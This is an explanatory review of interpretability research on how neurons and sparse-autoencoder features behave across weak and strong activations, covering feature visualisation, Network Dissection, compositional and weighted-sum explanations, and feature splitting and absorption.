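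*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead maximises the summed activation of several neurons that contributed to a decision, as a step towards describing the decision in words. This could help with neurons that respond to more than one concept. If three neurons each respond to cars and to a different second concept, only cars activate all three.

### Whether the images help people

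Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use visualisations to predict activations in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either visualisations made by the 2017 method or ordinary photographs.

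| Experiment and references shown | Visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 23 people, nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong image only | about 65% | 73% |

The visualisations helped people do better than the 50% expected from guessing, but photographs helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

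Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage in this comparison because they naturally resemble other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how a network handles natural images, which is a convincing answer if the goal is a description that predicts activations. The experiment provides less evidence about mixed features, which it did not test separately, although the harder channels often had varied reference images. It provides none about weak activations, because both test photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range to make the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues mention the concern that visualisations may miss whatever produces, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

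### Whether the network treats them like photographs

If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They visualised the output neurons, whose classes are known, and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

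Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In those layers, the network's response to a visualisation of a cat differed from its response to a photograph of a cat about as much as its response to a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since those layers detect simple textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images barely changes.

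Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on any method that relies on extremes. Suppose someone knows a feature's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them. For neural networks in general, this person still cannot be sure of predicting the activation on other inputs any better than by always guessing the midpoint. They also cannot reliably tell whether an activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value, because many different functions share the same extremes.

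A visualisation of the maximum could not distinguish the A and B neuron from a second neuron, ReLU(1.2 A + 0.4 B − 0.4), even though their weak activations differ. Both neurons give 0 when neither concept is present, 0.8 for A alone and 1.2 for A and B together, so the same images would maximise and minimise both. But B alone gives 0.2 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. With the frequencies used earlier, the first fires on 50,950 tokens per million and the second on 1,000.

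The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that visualisations are uninformative. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and Borowski's participants predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximising activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting class images to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO, the visualisation method that Hesse and colleagues used. In a user study, 58 participants also rated the new images as much better matches for the photographs that activate a neuron most. This result is partly built into the method, because the reference images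 for inner neurons are the patches that activate the neuron most.

In principle, the references could instead come from a middle activation range, which would produce an image representing the weaker activations. This would require finding the right real examples first, and if those examples covered several concepts, averaging their activations could blend those concepts again.

### Images as hypotheses

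Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that striking images can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not the images are representative. In an example they take from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. Its "optimal" input may be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all the noise, yet actual static never looks like that. They also think it is a weak hypothesis, though technically a refutable one, that a neuron's optimal image has certain qualities. A stronger hypothesis would predict how changing the neuron affects the network's output. They still see visualisations as a way to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

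If most photographs that activate a neuron show boats on water, they may not reveal whether the boat or the water matters. Visualisation can help because the optimisation adds things to the image that raise the activation, so a hull without water would suggest that the boat matters. The 2017 article's main argument for the method is that it separates cause from correlation in this way, but the separation is imperfect. Görgün and colleagues point out that background details such as grass can appear in a visualisation merely because they often accompany the real target. Stronger regularisation tends to make this worse because it pulls the image towards typical scenes.

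One neuron in the 2017 article shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. A single visualisation contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A diverse batch of visualisations included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur seemed a better guess. Real photographs broadly supported this guess and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

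Weak activations remain hard to interpret even with much more evidence. For the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues combined visualisations and photographs with five other lines of evidence, including rebuilding the detectors by hand. They concluded that curves cause the neurons to fire, but they could not rule out that the neurons also respond to a different stimulus that is rare or activates them more weakly.

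## Real inputs and labelled concepts, from weak to strong activation

Researchers can also study a feature by sorting real sentences or photographs by how strongly they activate it. Unlike an optimised image, the full list shows which inputs activate the feature weakly. Most researchers have looked only at the top of the list, and even those examples can be misleading.

### One neuron, several meanings

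In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then found the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each collection suggests a clear description of the neuron that doesn't fit the other two.

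To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, compared with 14% of 29 random sets. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with 33 random directions, each a mixture of all 768 neurons in random proportions. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, yet both annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With only 25 neurons, the true rate for neurons could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, so the true gap between neurons and random directions may be larger than the measured one. Even so, a convincing pattern among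 top examples is weak evidence that a neuron in this layer represents anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic for that reason alone. These sentences resembled one another more, relative to their nearest neighbours, when annotators had found a pattern. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in one collection therefore tend to differ in topic from those in another. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported about three times as many per direction as another.

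Activation strength may also play a part. The ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations in two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. If the researchers had merged two such collections, the weaker ten would have appeared further down the list and looked like a lower activation range with a different meaning.

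Some patterns did hold in all four collections, but finding them required looking at the full range of activations. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often 915 common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore probably do have a consistent meaning, though it can easily be missed by looking only at the top ten sentences.

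*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies another cause. Checking a description against top examples measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. It ignores inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. If most Quora questions about songs leave neuron 221 near zero, "the meaning of songs" is a poor description even on Quora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on several datasets, which would expose neuron 221's other meanings but would not show that song questions leave it inactive unless the tests included inactive examples.

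### Further down the list

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) automatically labels neurons in image networks. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large set. It then labels each neuron with the word that best fits the 100 images that activate it most, with a correction for words that would fit many neurons.

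In an appendix, they examined the neurons with the clearest labels in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images by activation. The labels generally fitted the top 0.1%, but many images in the wider samples showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these wider samples better than object labels did.

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, with 50 images per class. A perfect detector for one class could have only that class in its top 0.1%, which is 50 images, but its top 1% contains 500 images, and at least 450 of them must show something else. Colours appear in far more images, so their labels can still fit at weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng give much the same explanation.

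A good description depends on whether those other images activate the neuron appreciably and whether they have anything in common. Inspecting a few sampled images for hand-picked neurons cannot settle either question. The paper does acknowledge that some neurons may do different things in different activation ranges, and that a single label would then miss part of their behaviour.

### Measuring overlap with labelled concepts

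Interpreting examples depends on the reader's judgement. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement. They combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so they show which part of a photograph is the cat and which is the sofa.

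The units they studied were channels, which produce a coarse map of activations for each image. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, over all locations in all images. It enlarges the maps to the size of the images and marks every pixel above the threshold as active. For each concept, it then calculates the intersection over union (IoU), or overlap:

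overlap = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both)

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and the label "cat" covers 3,000, with 500 in common. The overlap is the 500 shared pixels divided by the 3,500 pixels in either set, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep only the highest-scoring one.

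This procedure can easily hide a mixed unit. In the example, the other 500 active pixels could all be on cars. If cars also cover 3,000 pixels, both concepts score 0.14 and the unit qualifies as a detector for either, but the method reports only one. The method also ignores the 99.5% of activations below the threshold, so it cannot detect a change of meaning at lower strengths. It can only find concepts that have labels. For example, it assigned the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people had described as "horizontal lines".

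Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The raters judged the labels against the most strongly activating image regions, so this test gives little evidence about weaker activations either. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

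Network Dissection provides some evidence against extending the BERT result to every network. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual units in that network therefore matched concepts much better than random directions did.

A likely reason is that the image network applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role, as in the toy models. The BERT coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied don't pass through such a function. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report a similar contrast within one image network. CLIP-Dissect's labels predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.17 for neurons that pass through such a function, but only 0.03 for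 coordinates of the main pathway between layers.

### Descriptions as logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by letting a description combine labels with "and", "or" and "not". A unit that responds to cats and to cars could then be described as "cat or car", which would raise the overlap from 0.14 for either label alone to 0.17 (1,000/6,000).

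There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so the method uses a beam search. The search keeps the ten best single labels, extends each with every other label, keeps the ten best results and repeats, up to a maximum of ten labels per formula. For one unit in ResNet-18, Network Dissection gives the label "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-label formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, with an overlap of 0.17. Averaged over the layer, the overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

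Some increase was inevitable, because the search could also choose longer formulas and kept whichever scored best. The search can also miss the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised a way to find the best formula and showed that 10% to 40% of beam-search formulas fall short of it when labels overlap, as "cat" and "black" do. A formula's general meaning is therefore more trustworthy than its exact wording.

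Readers also can't tell from a formula alone whether its labels belong together. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. The other 88 seemed to respond to a meaningful combination, but for 28 of these the labels looked unrelated until one saw the images. For example, "cradle or autobus or fire escape" described vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Someone who read only the formulas might have called 68 of the 128 units (53%) polysemantic.

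### A formula for each activation range

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold for these image units, so their 31% applies only to very strong activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applies the same idea to the rest of the activation range.

The method first collects all of a unit's nonzero activations over the dataset. The k-means algorithm then sorts these values into five groups so that each value is close to its group's average. The lowest and highest values in each group set the ends of an activation range. For each range, the method searches for the formula of up to three labels that best overlaps the pixels whose activations fall within it, so every unit receives five formulas. This search takes less than two minutes per unit, compared with about an hour for the earlier one, because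 it estimates the best score each formula could reach and skips formulas that cannot be the best match.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred k-means to fixed percentiles because a fixed cut might divide one concept's activations between two ranges. But k-means uses only the activation values, not the images, so it can lead to a similar mistake. For the A and B neuron, three groups would be enough if both concepts always appeared at full strength. If the strengths vary, no division of the range could separate a weak A from a strong B.

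The main experiments used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. In the lowest activation range, most formulas combined colours, such as "black or blue or grey", sometimes with a general label such as "sky". The same few formulas recurred across many units. When the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, it produced formulas of this kind for all five ranges. They concluded that the search produces these default labels when activations have no particular relation to the labelled concepts, and they call such a range unspecialised.

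| Activation range | Average overlap | Units for which the range is unspecialised | Predictions that change when the range is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The percentages of unspecialised ranges come from 128 random units. The researchers also examined DenseNet-161, at a layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. The middle range was unspecialised for 95% of units, and the lowest and highest ranges for 5% each. Unspecialised ranges are therefore mostly those near zero, and in a layer without a ReLU, strongly negative activations may need a description as much as strongly positive ones.

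An unspecialised range may still be meaningful. It could respond to a concept that has no label, as the vertical-rail detectors did, or to many rare concepts that no three-label formula could cover. Masking the weakest range changed nearly 10% of the network's predictions, so this range does affect the output, although it probably contains many more activations than the strongest range.

### Why the weakest range scores highest

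Overlap scores are highest for the weakest activations, at 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the strongest, mostly because of size. The higher score doesn't show that the method describes weak activations better, since in 93% of units it gives the weakest range a formula that it would also give an untrained network.

If an activation range covers a fraction p of all pixels and an unrelated formula covers a fraction q, their expected overlap is pq/(p + q − pq). This is 0.25 when the range covers a third of the pixels and the formula covers half, and 0.005 when each covers 1%. These sizes are illustrative, but they show that an overlap of 0.27 in a wide range might be barely better than chance, while 0.09 in a narrow range could be many times better than chance.

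La Rosa and colleagues argue that size cannot explain the change in labels, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average, yet colours become more common in the formulas as the range widens and objects become rarer. This is reasonable for single labels, but the search can combine several. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so "black or blue or grey" can cover a large part of an image, whereas three kinds of object usually cannot. The untrained networks are better evidence, because they show what the search returns when there are no learned concepts to find.

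Size also distorts comparisons between methods. The overlap averaged 0.15 over all five ranges, nearly twice the 0.08 that Mu and Andreas's method achieved on the strongest activations with formulas of the same length. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the two weakest ranges raise that average.

The decline in overlap has since appeared with different labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a model to mark the concepts in each image, so that a researcher can choose any list of concepts without hiring people to label the images. For 512 units of a ResNet-18, the average overlap fell from 0.21 in the weakest range to 0.08 in the strongest. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on human labels, but the study used the same overlap measure, which is biased towards large ranges.

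### From general to specific concepts

Above the unspecialised ranges, La Rosa and colleagues often found what they call progressive specialisation, in which weaker activations matched general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones matched more specific objects. One unit responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. A single description that mentions strength might be enough for this unit, as with the news classifier's nuclear-weapons feature. In another unit, different ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks, with no common concept linking them.

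The researchers also noticed that the weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strongest ones, so some of the specialisation may have a simpler explanation. The last layer of ResNet-18 normally divides an image into a grid of only 7 by 7 locations. To compare this grid with the labels, the method enlarges it, filling in intermediate values between high and low ones. If a unit responds only to a tower, the enlarged map will have a ring of intermediate activations around the tower, much of it over sky. The formula for the middle range might then include "sky" even though sky on its own never activates the unit.

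La Rosa and colleagues tested the formulas by masking everything except the labelled region and comparing the activations before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity was 0.62 in the middle activation range and 0.58 in the strongest. So the formulas for middling activations capture something about what drives the unit, at least as much as those for strong activations do. However, the test doesn't distinguish units that specialise from those that change meaning.

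### How many units change meaning

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels for all five activation ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this test, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas reported for the strongest activations.

The difference does not measure the share of units whose meaning changes with strength. According to a footnote in the paper, the judgement is subjective and the numbers are only an indication. The two studies also used different judges, and Mu and Andreas looked at one formula of up to ten labels, while La Rosa and colleagues looked at five formulas of up to three.

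More formulas also give more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each of a unit's five formulas had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of units (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such formula. The five ranges of a real unit are not independent, and this calculation ignores differences between them, but it shows that a figure near 85% could arise without any systematic change of meaning from weak to strong activation.

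The default labels also complicate the count of polysemantic units. The weakest range was unspecialised in 93% of units, so at most 7% had five formulas free of default labels. The judges accepted about 15% as non-polysemantic, so they must have ignored the colours in some units or counted them as related to the other concepts. If they treated colours as unrelated in other units, the 85% judged polysemantic is too high. A count restricted to specialised ranges, with several judges who did not know which range each formula came from, would be much more informative.

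These objections weaken the claim, but some units clearly match unrelated concepts at different strengths, as the windmill and closet unit does, and a method that stops at the top 0.5% cannot find them. The choice of five ranges seems less important, because when the researchers tried more ranges, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

### One weighted sum for the whole range

Five formulas with three labels each can give a single neuron fifteen concepts, which is hard to take in. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts, such as 2 × dog + 1 × pet. This description doesn't require dividing the activation range, because concepts with large weights account for strong activations and those with small weights account for weaker ones.

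To measure how much the strongest activations matter, they first removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect on average. The top 10% of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

These figures are compatible with Templeton and colleagues' view that the largest activations have the most influence. Each of the top 100 images mattered about eight times as much as an average image, but there were so few of them that weaker activations account for more of the neuron's overall contribution. Concentrating on the largest activations is still reasonable for learning what a neuron does in a particular extreme case.

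To build a description, the method needs an estimate of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. This can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For an image x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c₁ | x) is the probability that concept c₁ is present and w₁ is its weight. The method first fits weights for the full list of concepts, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a shorter description by adding one concept at a time. It stops when another concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02, or when it reaches ten concepts. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version used between four and five concepts per neuron on average.

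Neuron 136 in the network's last block, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and the largest weights in its description are for snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). It responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, which the methods based on top images missed entirely. Oikarinen and Weng present these as two distinct roles, though sled dogs may connect them. Neuron 140 changes less with activation strength. It responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different strengths.

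A weighted sum suits neurons that respond to concepts unequally, such as the A and B neuron, where it could recover both concepts and show that A has the larger effect. It works less well when concepts interact. If a neuron fires only for a saddled horse, a sum of "horse" and "saddle" wrongly predicts some activation for either one alone, while the formula "horse and saddle" would be exact. However, formulas treat all activations within a range as equal.

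Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions on images that they had not used to fit them. For the last block of ResNet-50, these were the average correlations between predicted and real activations:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Weighted sum, existing labels | 0.29 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 |

The comparison gives the weighted sums an advantage, because they use several concepts and aim to fit the whole activation range, while the other two methods give one label chosen for the strongest activations. It also omits the five-range formulas, the most obvious competing method. The test predicted activations with another version of SigLIP, which may have helped the SigLIP descriptions. With a CLIP model instead, their correlation fell to 0.30, still the best of the four. People seem to agree with the ranking, since weighted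 sums came first among five methods by a sizeable margin in a later crowdsourced study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025).

The best correlation, 0.38, corresponds to only about 14% of the variance. Replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones scored just 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. These low scores could come from the descriptions or from the model that turns them into predictions. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the problem lies in the neurons, many of which may have no simple description at any activation strength, and they suggest applying the method to dictionary features instead.

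## Dictionary learning and the mixing that remains

Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no simple description at any activation strength. If so, better descriptions can help only to a limited extent, and the alternative is to describe different units. Dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, so that a layer's activations on any input can be reproduced by adding up a few of them. Sparse autoencoders are the usual way to do this for language models.

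An alternative is to train a language model whose neurons each handle one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this and gave up, as they report in the Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Their neurons were still polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and receives four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three words in the remaining contexts, so its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, because its loss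 is lower.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes a layer's activations, a list of numbers x, and its encoder computes an activation for each dictionary feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's list of weights, cᵢ is its bias, and b is a fixed list of numbers that the SAE subtracts from every input. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

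x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Templeton and colleagues included the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the SAE's activations tiny and its directions long.

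The penalty is needed because reconstruction alone doesn't determine which features to use. With 4,096 directions for 512 neurons, infinitely many sums can reproduce the same x, and most of them use many features. Bricken and colleagues assume that only a few of the concepts a model represents are present on any one token. If that is right, the features in a sum with few terms are a good guess at which concepts are present.

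Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, though, so it encourages monosemantic features only indirectly, as *MonoLoss* (2026) points out. The dictionary with the lowest loss can therefore contain features that mix concepts, as in the horse-and-saddle example.

Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a limit on which features may be active. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, and BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold learned in training.

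Like the A and B neuron, the encoder computes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If wᵢ points mainly along one concept and slightly along another, the feature can fire strongly for the first and weakly for the second. So replacing neurons with dictionary features doesn't by itself prevent weak activations from having a different meaning than strong ones.

### Ratings across the activation range

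Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. They thought their earlier work had relied too much on top-activating examples, because many neurons that look monosemantic in those examples turn out to be polysemantic at lower activations. This time they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal-width intervals and sampled examples from all of them.

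One of the researchers tried to form a hypothesis about each unit and scored how well each interval fitted it, without knowing which units were neurons and which were dictionary features. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, while the median interval of a dictionary feature scored 12.

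That is a very large difference, though it comes from one annotator and a small sample. It is also poorer evidence about weak activations than it seems, because the median gives each equal-width interval the same weight, however few activations it contains. Most of a feature's activations may fall into the lowest one or two intervals, which were also the ones that fitted worst.

The study's clearest measurement of a single feature avoids this difficulty because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically, so the researchers could check every token on which the feature fired. Arabic made up 81% of these tokens overall, 98% of those with an activation above 5, and only 25% of those on which the feature was barely active.

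Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text, so even 25% is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance. The weakest activations still carry information about Arabic, but reading them as "Arabic" would be wrong three times out of four. A second model and SAE, trained from a different random start, had a very similar Arabic feature that was more specific at low strengths. Some of the weak mixing therefore probably depends on the training run and not on anything the model needs.

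Apparent mixing can also come from the test, as it did for a feature for DNA sequences. The feature's weaker activations often fell on text that the automatic test did not count as DNA. When the researchers looked at examples of disagreement, all but two involved DNA in a form the test missed, such as letters separated by spaces.

### Weak activations in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate dictionary features, and its ratings also showed that the features were less specific at weaker activations. When they had it rate randomly chosen units, the dictionary features were on average more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

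*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, draws a harsher conclusion from the same ratings, comparing the "Golden Gate Bridge" label to calling water "the drowning liquid". A median example of text that activates the feature is rated "irrelevant". The critic estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

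Both positions can be right, because they weigh activations differently. Suppose a feature activates 100 times, 10 times at strength 1 and 90 times at strength 0.1. The 10 strong activations supply 53% of the total activation (10 out of 19). Templeton and colleagues care about influence on the model's output, where strength matters, while the critic cares about what an observer can infer when the feature fires.

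The critic's example is an alarm that shuts a system down whenever a "code error" feature fires. It would go off constantly for other reasons, and raising the threshold would make it miss real errors. A reply to the post agrees that strength matters, and adds that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but still harms them. The weak activations evidently have some function that a label based on the strong ones doesn't describe.

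### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary could reduce this mixing by giving more concepts their own features. In practice, some of the added features come from *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from about 1 million to 34 million features.

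Splitting a feature sometimes makes it easier to describe. Of the three base64 features, one fired mainly on letters and one mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A feature can look mixed because it represents a single concept too narrow for the reader to recognise.

Splitting also uses up the extra features in a larger dictionary. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Subdividing something so common improves reconstruction on far more tokens than separating two rare concepts does.

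Templeton and colleagues measured how large a dictionary must be to include features for rare concepts. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features to have that chance. Their largest SAE had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were working, since about 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In this SAE they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all. The missing boroughs need not be part of mixed features, since several features together can specify a place, but their absence shows that even this dictionary was far from having one feature per concept.

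A different failure, *feature absorption*, comes from the sparsity penalty. Following earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe it in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* as a general feature failing to activate on specific cases because other features have taken over its role.

The SAE's loss can favor features that mix concepts. Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the penalty on a dog is 2λ. A single feature along the combined direction needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good. The loss is therefore lower when the "dog" feature also includes the animal direction and the "animal" feature does not activate on dogs.

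The description "animals" then fits every example on which the general feature fires, but wrongly predicts that it will fire on dogs. Top-activating examples don't include the dogs, so they can't reveal this error. Adding features makes absorption possible, because dogs can be absorbed only if the dictionary has a "dog" feature. The general "a" feature that Peng and colleagues saw disappear and return as their dictionaries grew may be an example of absorption.

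### Word senses that share a feature

More recent work has tried to measure how much mixing is left. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses sentences in which people have labelled the meaning of a word that has several, such as "bank". It calls a unit sense-blind if its average activations for two meanings of a word differ by less than half a standard deviation. In public SAEs for GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer were sense-blind. An SAE with 128,000 features gave nearly the same figures as one with 32,000. For another small model, Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

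These percentages don't measure how many features are badly mixed. The study interprets most sense-blind units as detectors of a word's form, and the word itself is an accurate short description of such a feature. A feature for something unrelated to meaning, such as the start of a sentence, would also respond the same way to both senses of "bank" without combining any concepts.

The study's main example does look like a description failure. One GPT-2 feature is automatically labeled as responding to words that intensify a description of sound or scale, yet it is active on 47.5% of inputs and responds alike to the meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The study interprets the feature as encoding word form. But a feature that fires for so many unrelated words can hardly be detecting the form of any one of them, and it may have no useful description.

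Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to train the mixing away. His method starts from earlier work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a small second SAE on the directions of a first one and found that many directions were themselves sums. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trains the two SAEs together and adds a penalty to the main one for each direction that the small one can rebuild easily:

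pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the small SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 for a poor one, and σ² controls how quickly it falls. The penalty therefore pushes the main SAE toward directions that are not simple combinations of a shared set.

In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one feature for both baked cookies and website cookies, and the jointly trained SAE separated them. In GPT-2 large, "too" went from one feature to two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". "Let" went from one feature to three, for uses such as "let's go", "let me now turn to" and giving permission.

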